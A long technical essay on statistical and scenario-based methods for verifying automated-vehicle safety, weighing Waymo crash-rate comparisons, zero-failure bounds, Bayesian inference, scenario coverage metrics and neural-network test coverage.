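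*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for such comparisons. They include matching crash definitions, describing the deployment, reporting uncertainty and, where a bias can't be removed, erring towards underestimating the automated system's safety. The working group included staff of Waymo and its then competitor Cruise, alongside university, insurance and road-safety researchers. Waymo says its method follows the checklist. Following it makes the choices behind a comparison easier to examine, but doesn't fill gaps in the data on human drivers.

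Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims led by the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no equally direct comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

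### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, made its own comparison, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates from the federal reports, as well as incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. From the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged a person would typically have reported to the police. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles, which had covered about 50 million miles.

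Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate overall, 76% below it in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, its rate was 4% higher, but IIHS notes that the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, but misjudgements are unlikely to account for the result. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 200 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to discard about 136 by mistake. Empty cars could also bias the injury comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Auto Service World reports that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the reportable crashes had no occupants. The airbag figures help check for this bias, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard,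 and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but its mileage data comes from Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They also found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. The evidence therefore covers one company's cars, on city streets, in places with little snow.

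### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths and contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The category omits crashes for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report, and those in which another vehicle crashed without touching the Waymo car.

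Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the US death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that rate would produce 3.3 deaths on average. This is only a rough benchmark, because the rate includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. The distance a fleet needs to demonstrate a rate below 1.20 with 95% confidence rises with each death, from about 250 million miles if nobody dies to 395 million after one death, 525 million after two and 646 million after three. Waymo's distance would be enough only if there were no deaths. Three deaths would be unremarkable, since a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer 59% of the time.

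The large reduction in serious injuries makes a high death rate less likely but doesn't rule it out. The RAVE checklist advises caution in applying results from one severity level to another, because minor and severe crashes can have different causes. Waymo argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also reports that in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are reasonable grounds for optimism, but they rely on design and simulation, which counting crashes was supposed to make unnecessary.

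### Too few events in each slice

Dividing the data by city or type of crash can reveal weaknesses that the average hides, but each part then has fewer events.

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The same percentage represents very different amounts of evidence. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles at a benchmark of 0.22 serious crashes per million predict 1.9 crashes. The chance of none at all is

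$$e^{-1.9} \approx 0.15$$

so about one in seven fleets that were no safer than human drivers would have the same perfect record. In Austin, the benchmark predicts 3.6 crashes and the chance of none is 3%. In Los Angeles, it predicts 10, and the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

Austin too now has enough data on injuries of any severity, which are more common. Waymo's rates imply about 11 injury crashes there against 68 expected, a reduction of 84%. IIHS used a different measure, but this result suggests that the institute's unfavourable finding for Austin reflected the small sample.

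Crash types raise the same problem. The fleet had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have 9 or fewer about 17% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from 68% fewer such crashes than expected to 31% more. So the data don't establish whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at avoiding head-on crashes of this severity.

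*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) reports no statistically significant disadvantage for Waymo's cars in any of eleven crash types over 56.7 million miles. This is reassuring for common crash types but provides little evidence about rare ones. Suppose the human rate predicts one crash of some type and the automated cars are twice as dangerous. A significant excess would require at least four crashes, and the cars would have that many only 14% of the time.

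The zero-failure bound, n = 3/p, limits how finely one can divide the data. Each slice must cover enough miles for human drivers to have had about three crashes. With fewer miles, even a crash-free record is not enough to show at 95% confidence that the system crashes less often than they do. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which is enough for at most 19 equal slices, whereas the six-parameter cut-in had a million. Counting crashes therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality only when a single crash rate for the whole operating distribution is enough.

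Splitting crashes by type is informative when there are enough of them. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports from the IIHS study that automated vehicles ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into them only 40% less often. Cars that brake without cause would be struck from behind more often, but so would cars that brake normally in front of inattentive drivers, and a crash count can't distinguish these causes. Near misses would provide more events for studying such questions if they turn out to predict crashes.

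### Evidence that arrives after the exposure

The zero-failure bound also lets us estimate how many people would die during the test. Because n × p is about 3, a fleet no safer than human drivers would kill an average of about three people over the required distance, however low the human rate is. Even if a fleet really were 20% safer, about 99 people would die in the driving needed to show it. A regulator who requires statistical proof from the road before allowing a car on the road could never approve one, because collecting that proof requires the car to be on the road already.

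Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether software is safe enough to release, then checks that decision against the crash record. Using the record as a check is defensible, and Waymo does not claim that the record can supply the safety metric on its own.

The software also keeps changing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that miles support a reliability claim only if the same software version drove them. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data for each. It also points out that studies of automatic braking pool data even across manufacturers.

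Two of Waymo's data releases allow a partial check of whether newer software or expansion made the overall injury rate worse. In the injury-crash types that both releases list, Waymo had 111 crashes through December 2025, against 645 expected. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals leaves 56 crashes, against 344 expected, for the first half of 2026. The reduction was 83% in the earlier period and 84% in the later one, so there is no sign that the rate got worse, provided that Waymo did not revise its older figures between releases.

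Early figures are a poor guide to such trends. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, and the rate is now 0.67. The earlier figure is based on only three crashes in 7.1 million miles, which is compatible with any rate from 0.09 to 1.2. The mix of cities has also changed since then.

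If an update doubled Waymo's current injury rate, the company would need about 13 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It reports driving millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. If the update doubled only the rate of serious injuries, detection would take about 800 million miles, three times the distance the fleet has ever driven. The miles are also less independent than the bound assumes, because all the cars share their software. Recalls have followed conditions that developers had not foreseen.

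### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The zero-failure bound ignores any evidence about a car from before its first mile. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) include this evidence using a method they call conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that prior, which engineers can rarely justify. Zhao and colleagues instead require the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate that no real vehicle could beat. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

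To claim a rate below p after n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and setting the confidence to 95% gives, approximately,

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

If p is the human death rate of 2013 and ε is a hundredth of it, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about one half. However, 95% confidence in the RAND calculation means that an unsafe fleet has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while in the Bayesian calculation 95% is the probability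 that the fleet is safe.

A single death removes the saving, and the same theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles for the assessor with 90% confidence. The worst prior now places that 90% at the lowest death rate allowed, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so one death counts heavily against the favourable hypothesis.

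The method can also carry evidence from one city or software version to the next. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor has confidence φ that it is no more dangerous in city B. If φ is 100%, the car needs no further testing in city B. If φ is 99%, it must drive 19 million miles there without a death. If φ is 80%, it must drive 170 million, more than in city A, because the assessor began with 90% confidence in the car's safety in city A but knows about city B only by comparison. The same figures apply to a software update.

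Both θ and φ have to come from evidence other than road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying the simpler subsystems that bring a car to a safe stop, and drawing on the records of similar systems. The test miles saved therefore depend on how good that evidence is, and an assessor who overstates it will accept an unsafe car sooner.

Crash data also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine records that show when a component failed but not how. In their example, a safety monitor can fail by intervening without cause or by not intervening when it should. They find that leaving out this distinction can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

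Earlier work by Bishop and colleagues offers a partial answer to the problem of exposure. A company starts with a small deployment and claims safety only for a limited number of miles ahead. If it completes those miles without a failure, it can use them to support a claim about a longer distance and expand the deployment. The first passengers still rely only on evidence gathered before the deployment, but there are fewer of them.

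## Second view: cover the operating conditions with scenarios

A crash count weights each driving condition by how often it occurs in traffic, so rare conditions barely affect it. Suppose a robotaxi meets some unusual situation once in 10 million miles and injures somebody one time in ten. That adds one injury crash per 100 million miles to the roughly 67 that Waymo's cars have over that distance, which is too small a change to notice. Yet anyone caught in the situation faces a one-in-ten risk. The argument for coverage is that showing a system is safe requires evidence from every relevant condition, however rare.

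Scenario test results also remain valid after changes that make an average out of date. A fleet's failure rate changes when the fleet moves from a dry city to a snowy one, but a test of how the car brakes on snow is valid in both. Engineers can run that test in simulation or on a track before the car carries passengers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" in its guidance on machine learning, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The coverage must have the "necessary level of completeness", but EASA does not specify how an applicant should demonstrate it.

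### From a storyboard to a test

In the car industry, the German research project PEGASUS developed a basic framework for testing with scenarios. Its example was a motorway chauffeur, a system that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows other cars through traffic jams and changes lanes. This is a level 3 system, so the driver may do other things but must take over when the system signals, according to the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The project ended in June 2019, and a successor, VV-Methods, addressed city driving.

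Hungar (2018) sets out the steps in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*. Engineers first list the ways traffic could become critical. They describe each one as a functional scenario, a rough storyboard in words, such as "a car from the next lane cuts in ahead". They turn each storyboard into a logical scenario, derive concrete scenarios from it, run them and select the critical ones. Finally, they rate each hazard by exposure, criticality and severity, and add up the ratings in a risk chart.

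Hungar's slides call for exhaustive testing of each logical scenario, which would take 10¹⁸ runs for the eighteen-parameter cut-in. The risk chart also requires the frequency of each hazard, so the operating distribution is still needed at the end.

A less demanding target is to run as many scenarios as a fleet would meet over the distance that a crash count requires. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) found that, under its assumptions, this number was about ten times what engineers could feasibly simulate.

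### Scoring a set of scenarios

The European project SUNRISE built a safety assurance framework around scenarios, and de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, reviewed the metrics it can use. They sort them into six types:

| Metric | What it measures | Example for a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains everything the test needs | Whether it specifies road friction |
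| Coverage | How much of the ODD the scenarios address | Share of gap and speed combinations tested |
| Criticality | How dangerous a scenario is | Shortest time to collision |
| Diversity | How much scenarios differ | Gaps of 15 and 15.1 metres add little to each other |
| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs | Cut-ins per hour of driving |
| Complexity | How challenging a scenario is | Number of other vehicles nearby |

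Engineers mostly use coverage to decide when to stop testing. De Gelder and colleagues repeat two conditions that Alexander and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2015: the metric should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first condition because it has no maximum. Another measure estimates the total space that scenarios could occupy by fitting a growth curve to the space already covered. It gives a percentage, but reaches 100% only with infinite data.

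The metrics that meet both conditions start from a finite list of states, labels or parameter ranges. Someone has to write that list, and a perfect score can hide how little testing was needed to reach it. De Gelder and colleagues describe a metric by Weissensteiner and colleagues that considers each continuous parameter separately. For the eighteen-parameter cut-in, ten tests could cover all ten steps of every parameter. The first test would set every parameter to its first step, the second would set every parameter to its second step, and so on. Together, they would cover only ten of the 10¹⁸ combinations.

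A low score can also be misleading. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel, which no test will ever cover and no car needs to handle. Before calculating coverage, engineers therefore have to decide which combinations to require.

### Shrinking the space

Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, define coverage over combinations. They divide the range of each parameter into steps, or bins, and count a combination of bins as covered once at least one test falls inside it:

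$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required combinations covered}}{\text{required combinations}}$$

Testing is complete only when the coverage ratio reaches 1. A million tests of the eighteen-parameter cut-in scenario give a ratio of at most 10⁻¹², so engineers have to reduce the number of cases to be covered.

A first step is to group parameters that describe similar conditions. Precipitation type and intensity, for instance, could become a single parameter. If the two had ten values each and the new one also has ten, the number of combinations falls by a factor of ten. But the same value might then cover both light snow and heavy rain, which affect braking differently. Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting grouped ranges again to check whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

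The next step removes combinations that are physically impossible, such as rain in a tunnel. If the dependence between two parameters is only statistical, some combinations are unlikely but still possible, and removing them would discard the rare conditions that coverage is meant to include. Stefani and colleagues would allow a filter based on probability only if the certification authority accepts it. A statistical model of how parameters vary together can help to set priorities, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations that a strict criterion requires.

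Reducing the number of combinations also takes many such rules. A rule that removes half of 10¹⁸ combinations leaves 5 × 10¹⁷. Getting down to a million would take about forty rules, each halving what the others left.

Engineers can also save tests by using narrow bins only where small changes affect safety. The cut-in shows why this is harder than it sounds. If the automated car starts to brake after one second, it avoids a crash when the gap is at least

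$$g = v \cdot 1\,\text{s} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration that the road allows. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, this gap is 12 metres on a dry road and about 19 on packed snow. At 16 metres per second, it is 32 metres and about 59. Narrow bins around 12 metres would help in only one of these four cases. An engineer needs narrow bins along most of the gap axis, or bins whose position depends on speed and friction.

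*Tests and Audit Requirements*, the final report on testing from the French project PRISSMA, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes the same trade-off. A coarse grid can miss dangerous cases that fall between its values, while a fine grid needs more computing power than engineers have. The report describes a simulation study in which almost a third of all scenarios lay next to the border between success and failure, and attributes the high share to the number of dimensions. A scenario counts as a border case if at least one of its neighbours, the scenarios that differ from it by at most one step in each parameter, has a different outcome. With eighteen parameters, a scenario has 3¹⁸ − 1 neighbours, or about 387 million.

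Clustering reduces the number of tests by choosing representatives from groups of similar scenarios. Stefani and colleagues cite Weissensteiner's use of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each scenario to the nearest of k centres. They object that it ignores complex interactions between parameters. Distance is also a poor measure of similarity when even the nearest of a million random tests is a third as far away as a typical one.

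Finally, engineers can divide the ODD into small sub-domains. Stefani and colleagues cite Schäfer and Cichon, who call these micro-ODDs and represent obstacles as generic volumes instead of listing every possible object. If a sub-domain fixes eight of the eighteen parameters, the other ten have 10¹⁰ combinations, which a computer running a million simulations a second would finish in under three hours. All 10⁸ sub-domains together still have 10¹⁸ combinations, but the division lets a company start operating in one sub-domain at a time, with full evidence for each.

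### Pairs and triples instead of full combinations

Combinatorial testing sets a smaller target. Under t-way coverage, every combination of values of any t parameters must appear in at least one test. With d parameters of v values each, the number of these combinations is

$$\binom{d}{t}\,v^{t}$$

The cut-in has 153 pairs of parameters, each with 100 combinations of values, which makes 15,300 combinations. It has 816 triples of parameters, each with 1,000 combinations of values, which makes 816,000.

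The number of tests is smaller still, because one run covers 153 pairs and 816 triples at once. At least 10ᵗ tests are necessary, since each test covers only one combination of values for any given t parameters. Random tests give an upper limit. The probability that n random tests all miss a given combination is (1 − 10⁻ᵗ)ⁿ. When n is large enough that the average number of missed combinations is below one, some set of n tests covers every combination.

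| Parameters combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,300 | 100 | 959 |
| 3 | 816,000 | 1,000 | about 13,600 |
| 4 | 30.6 million | 10,000 | about 172,000 |
| 6 | 18.6 billion | 1 million | about 24 million |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) applies the same idea to the data used to train and test neural networks. Experts first list conditions such as the weather, the landscape and whether something partly hides a pedestrian. Projection coverage then measures how well the data cover k of these conditions at a time, ignoring the rest.

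Cheng and colleagues also let experts weight the values of each condition, so that important combinations need more than one data point. In one of their examples, two values that each have a weight of three need nine data points for their combination. With twenty conditions, three values each and equal weights, there are 1,710 pairs or 30,780 triples to cover, instead of about 3.5 billion full combinations. The paper gives 10,260 for the triples, but its formula yields 30,780.

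Coverage is harder to calculate when constraints exclude some combinations. Computing full coverage exactly then means counting every combination still allowed, which Cheng and colleagues show is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Projection coverage only requires checking whether each small combination is possible. But they prove that finding the smallest set of tests for triples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their prototype generated synthetic images for a network that detects the car ahead, which shows that engineers can apply the criterion but doesn't show that it finds more faults.

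Tests that meet the smaller target are not guaranteed to reveal failures that need more than t conditions at once. The crash on snow needed four: a short gap, a high closing speed, a slippery road and light poor enough to delay detection. A set of tests can contain every triple without containing that combination. A set of 13,600 random scenarios has a 74% chance of including any particular combination of four values, 13% for five and 1.4% for six. The chance is higher if the failure extends over several neighbouring bins. Whether triples are enough depends on how many factors usually combine in a failure, and that has to come from accident and software data.

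Engineers can add further tests where they expect trouble. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) is named after the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. Its method uses combinatorial testing to create partly specified scenarios, then samples the continuous parameters within each. In experiments, the resulting test sets were more effective than those from existing coverage-based sampling, and they improved further when earlier results guided the choice of new samples.

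### Counting combinations for an aircraft system

Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft, the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
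| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 options | 9 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team then fixed the intruder's vertical speed, because the intruder flies level in their scenarios, and left out the previous advice, because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, a reduction of 99.7%. The smaller space also supports a narrower claim, because covering it fully would not show that anyone had tested the system against a climbing intruder or after each kind of previous advice.

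Two constraints reduce the space further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft can't get close enough in the time left. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a near collision, and the aircraft can close at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude, in feet, is therefore

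$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau\right)$$

After about 26 seconds, this limit reaches the full range of 1,500 feet. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The two constraints leave 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations, a reduction of 60.2%. Judging each bin by its centre gives exactly this count. 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time meet the altitude limit, and half of the 32 vertical speeds remain for each, which gives 4,776 × 16 = 76,416.

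Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but their numbers give some reason to doubt this. If they did judge bins by their centres, they removed 1,088 combinations that lie partly within the altitude limit. The constraint that excludes aircraft moving apart is a larger concern, since it alone removes 96,000 of the 192,000 combinations. The altitude limit allows for the aircraft's worst vertical manoeuvre, whereas this constraint relies on the aircraft keeping its present course. A faulty system could tell a pilot who is safely descending away from the intruder to climb back towards it.

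The team then checked existing simulation data against the bins. The data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), with an average of about 300 rows each. Only 2,001 of these combinations were in the reduced space, so coverage there was 2.62%. Coverage fell because the team considered more than two thirds of the 6,455 combinations irrelevant.

The list of 74,415 uncovered combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new scenarios. The low coverage figure is not evidence against VerticalCAS, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the space. An earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace also proposed dividing the ODD into parts and checking that each contained enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, that report demonstrated this only for mission patterns and operating environments, and assessed the result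 by eye.

The study, described in the paper as a proof of concept, covers an aviation case with five variables, three of which remained after the first reduction. It didn't need to group parameters and assumed that every part of a parameter's range was equally critical, so two of the steps meant for larger problems remain untried. Removing 60% of the combinations in the eighteen-parameter cut-in scenario would still leave 4 × 10¹⁷.

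### When to stop looking for new scenario types

Dividing cut-ins into bins doesn't help if the important scenario isn't a cut-in. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how much driving data engineers must collect before they can consider their list of scenario types complete. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of football stickers.

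*Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) mentions two variations on this puzzle, and driving involves both: some types are rarer than others, and nobody knows how many types exist. Hauer and colleagues deal with the unknown types in four steps:

1. Assign every recorded scenario to a type and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, with an assumed probability p, and scale down the others to make room for it.
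3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws S that is enough in, say, 95% of the simulations.

If engineers have collected more than S scenarios without finding a new type, they can stop looking for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four distributions with between 6 and 45 known types. With p at one in a thousand and 95% confidence, three needed 2,991, 3,001 and 3,063 scenarios. The number of known types hardly mattered, because the imaginary type was the rarest and usually appeared last. The fourth distribution needed about 46,000, because some of its known types were even rarer.

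When the imaginary scenario type is much rarer than the others, the simulations match the zero-failure bound, S ≈ 3/p, where p is now the rate of the unseen scenario type instead of the crash rate. For example, ruling out a type that occurs once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of recordings.

The bound can also support a broader claim than Hauer and colleagues make. Suppose engineers fix their list of scenario types, then record R further scenarios and find that every one matches a type on the list. They can then say with 95% confidence that all the missing types together make up less than 3/R of traffic. With 50,000 scenarios, that limit is 6 in 100,000.

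Both claims require independent samples from the roads where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country are unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. They also acknowledge that p is hard to choose in advance. Three of their four distributions are fictional, so the experiments illustrate the method but don't show how much data a real system needs.

The answer also depends on how finely engineers divide scenarios into types. If "cut-in" becomes "cut-in by a lorry in rain", each type is rarer and takes longer to find. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the method to scenario types found by a clustering algorithm in motorway data. It also reverses the calculation, using the number of recorded scenarios to find how common a type must be for the data to contain it. Hauer and colleagues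 point out that different measures of similarity can produce different numbers of clusters, and that certification authorities may find such clusters hard to interpret.

With a complete list of scenario types, testers would still have to decide how thoroughly to test each one. Hauer and colleagues treat that as a separate question and answer only the question about types.

### Faults in covered bins

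A test can cover a bin and still miss the faults in it. Stefani and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using Jeffrey Voas's model of software faults. For a test to reveal a fault, the program must execute the faulty part, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must affect the output. Covering a bin satisfies at most the first condition.

For example, suppose a car cuts in 60 metres ahead in poor light, travelling 8 metres per second slower than the automated car, and the perception network takes two seconds to detect it. By then the gap is 44 metres, and gentle braking at about 0.7 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a crash. The test passes and its bin counts as covered. With an initial gap of 15 metres, the same delay would cause a crash before the automated car began to brake.

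One test per bin is also very little evidence. If a system fails in a tenth of the scenarios in a bin, a single random test misses the problem nine times out of ten. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails in less than a tenth takes 29 random tests in each bin, all without a failure. The 76,416 combinations in the VerticalCAS study would therefore need 2.2 million tests. That is not far above the 1.97 million rows the team already had, but the tests would have to be spread evenly over the bins. Even then, a limit of one failure in ten would be far too high for events as dangerous as an aircraft collision.

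Stefani and colleagues reply that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A covered bin shows only that somebody tested those conditions, so engineers need other evidence that the system behaved correctly there. They suggest deliberately adding faults to the system and checking whether the tests detect them. Their reply answers the objection as long as nobody presents a coverage score as a measure of safety.

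Another objection is that if every bin counts equally, engineers may spend most of their tests on conditions that rarely occur. Cotroneo and colleagues, whom Stefani and colleagues cite, instead choose software tests according to how often each input occurs in use. This reduces the average failure rate faster, but it again neglects rare conditions.

Bins also describe the road in an engineer's terms. A neural network may represent two images from the same bin very differently and two from distant bins almost identically, so covering the operating conditions doesn't guarantee coverage of the network's inputs and internal states.

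## The second view applied to neural networks

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and eighteen scenario parameters determine few of them. Two images from the same bin of the ODD can differ in thousands of pixels if the pedestrian wears a different coat or a reflection crosses the windscreen. The network may then detect the pedestrian in only one of the images.

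Researchers have therefore looked for coverage measures based on what happens inside the network or on a shorter description learned from data. Most of these measures assume that a system behaves similarly on inputs whose descriptions are close.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure the share of a program's code that their tests execute. This is uninformative for a neural network, because every image runs through the same code. However, the output of each neuron, the basic unit of the network, changes from image to image. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test.

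A few tests can be enough for high neuron coverage. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and each exceeds its threshold on a random 5% of images, independently of the others. After 100 images, an average of 1,000 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ neurons, or about six, are still uncovered, so average coverage is above 99%. But the neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of being above or below their thresholds, about 10³⁰¹, and 100 images can produce at most 100 of them. Like covering each scenario parameter separately, neuron coverage doesn't measure how many combinations have been tested.

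*Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) cites three studies that found no significant correlation between coverage measures of this kind and how well tests reveal faults. It also points out that most evaluations of these measures use adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Such evaluations concern a network's robustness to small changes more than its correctness on ordinary images. Neuron coverage also requires access to the network itself, which people testing a whole vehicle often lack.

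### Mapping tests by their features

Neelofar and Aleti propose metrics that need only a description of each test scenario and its outcome. The description consists of features such as speed, distance or the number of right turns. An algorithm groups similar features, takes one from each group, and selects the combination that best predicts whether the car fails. A linear projection then places every scenario on a two-dimensional map by minimising

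$$\lVert F - BZ \rVert^2 + \lVert Y - CZ \rVert^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad Z = AF$$

F contains the features, Y the outcomes and Z the positions on the map. The matrix A calculates the positions, and B and C estimate the features and outcomes, respectively, from them. The first term favours a map that preserves the features, and the second favours one that separates failures from safe runs.

One metric is the area of this map that all the tests occupy, and another is the area where failures outnumber safe runs. A coverage score divides the occupied area by the area that tests could occupy, given the highest and lowest value of each feature and the correlations between features.

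Neelofar and Aleti used two existing sets of simulated tests, one with 28,964 scenarios for the Apollo driving system and one with 5,639 for lane keeping. About 45% of the scenarios in each set ended in failure. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, with failures making up between 5% and 75% of each sample, and compared the metrics with the number of failures.

| Metric | Correlation with the number of failures |
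|---|---|
| Area where failures predominate | Very high and significant in both sets |
| Coverage score | Moderate, not significant |
| Area of all tests | Very low |
| Distance between scenarios | Moderate to high, not always significant |
| Shannon index (variety and evenness of feature values) | Positive in one set, negative in the other |
| Compression distance, standard deviation | None, or not significant |

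The strong result is less useful than it looks because the area where failures predominate is calculated from the failures themselves. A sample with 1,875 failures will usually have a larger area of this kind than one with 125. A tester can't use this metric to judge whether a set of tests missed faults, and a car that passes every test scores zero whether the tests were thorough or trivial. The two metrics that measure how widely the tests are spread had weak or insignificant correlations. The experiment was also a poor test of these two metrics, since Neelofar and Aleti set the share of failures in each sample beforehand instead of comparing how many failures widely and narrowly spread sets of tests found.

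Building the map and calculating the areas took less than 50 seconds for 10,000 scenarios, whereas the compression distance, which measures similarity by how well scenarios compress together, was too slow for large sets. But a two-dimensional map has to place many different scenarios at the same point. The tests also determine the map's outer boundary, so if no test included snow, the coverage score would not show that snow was missing.

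### Adding up small cells

Coverage says nothing about how often a system fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two by dividing a network's possible inputs into m small cells. They estimate the probability P_i that an input falls in cell i and the failure rate λ_i within that cell, then add up the products:

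$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i\,\lambda_i$$

Such estimates for a car's networks could help to supply the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

A made-up pedestrian detector with only three cells shows the calculation. Real cells would be far smaller and contain nearly identical images.

| Cell | Probability | Failure rate in the cell | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
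| Night, street lights | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Night, unlit road, rain | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0048 |

The detector misses about one pedestrian in 208, and nearly two thirds of the misses happen in the rarest cell.

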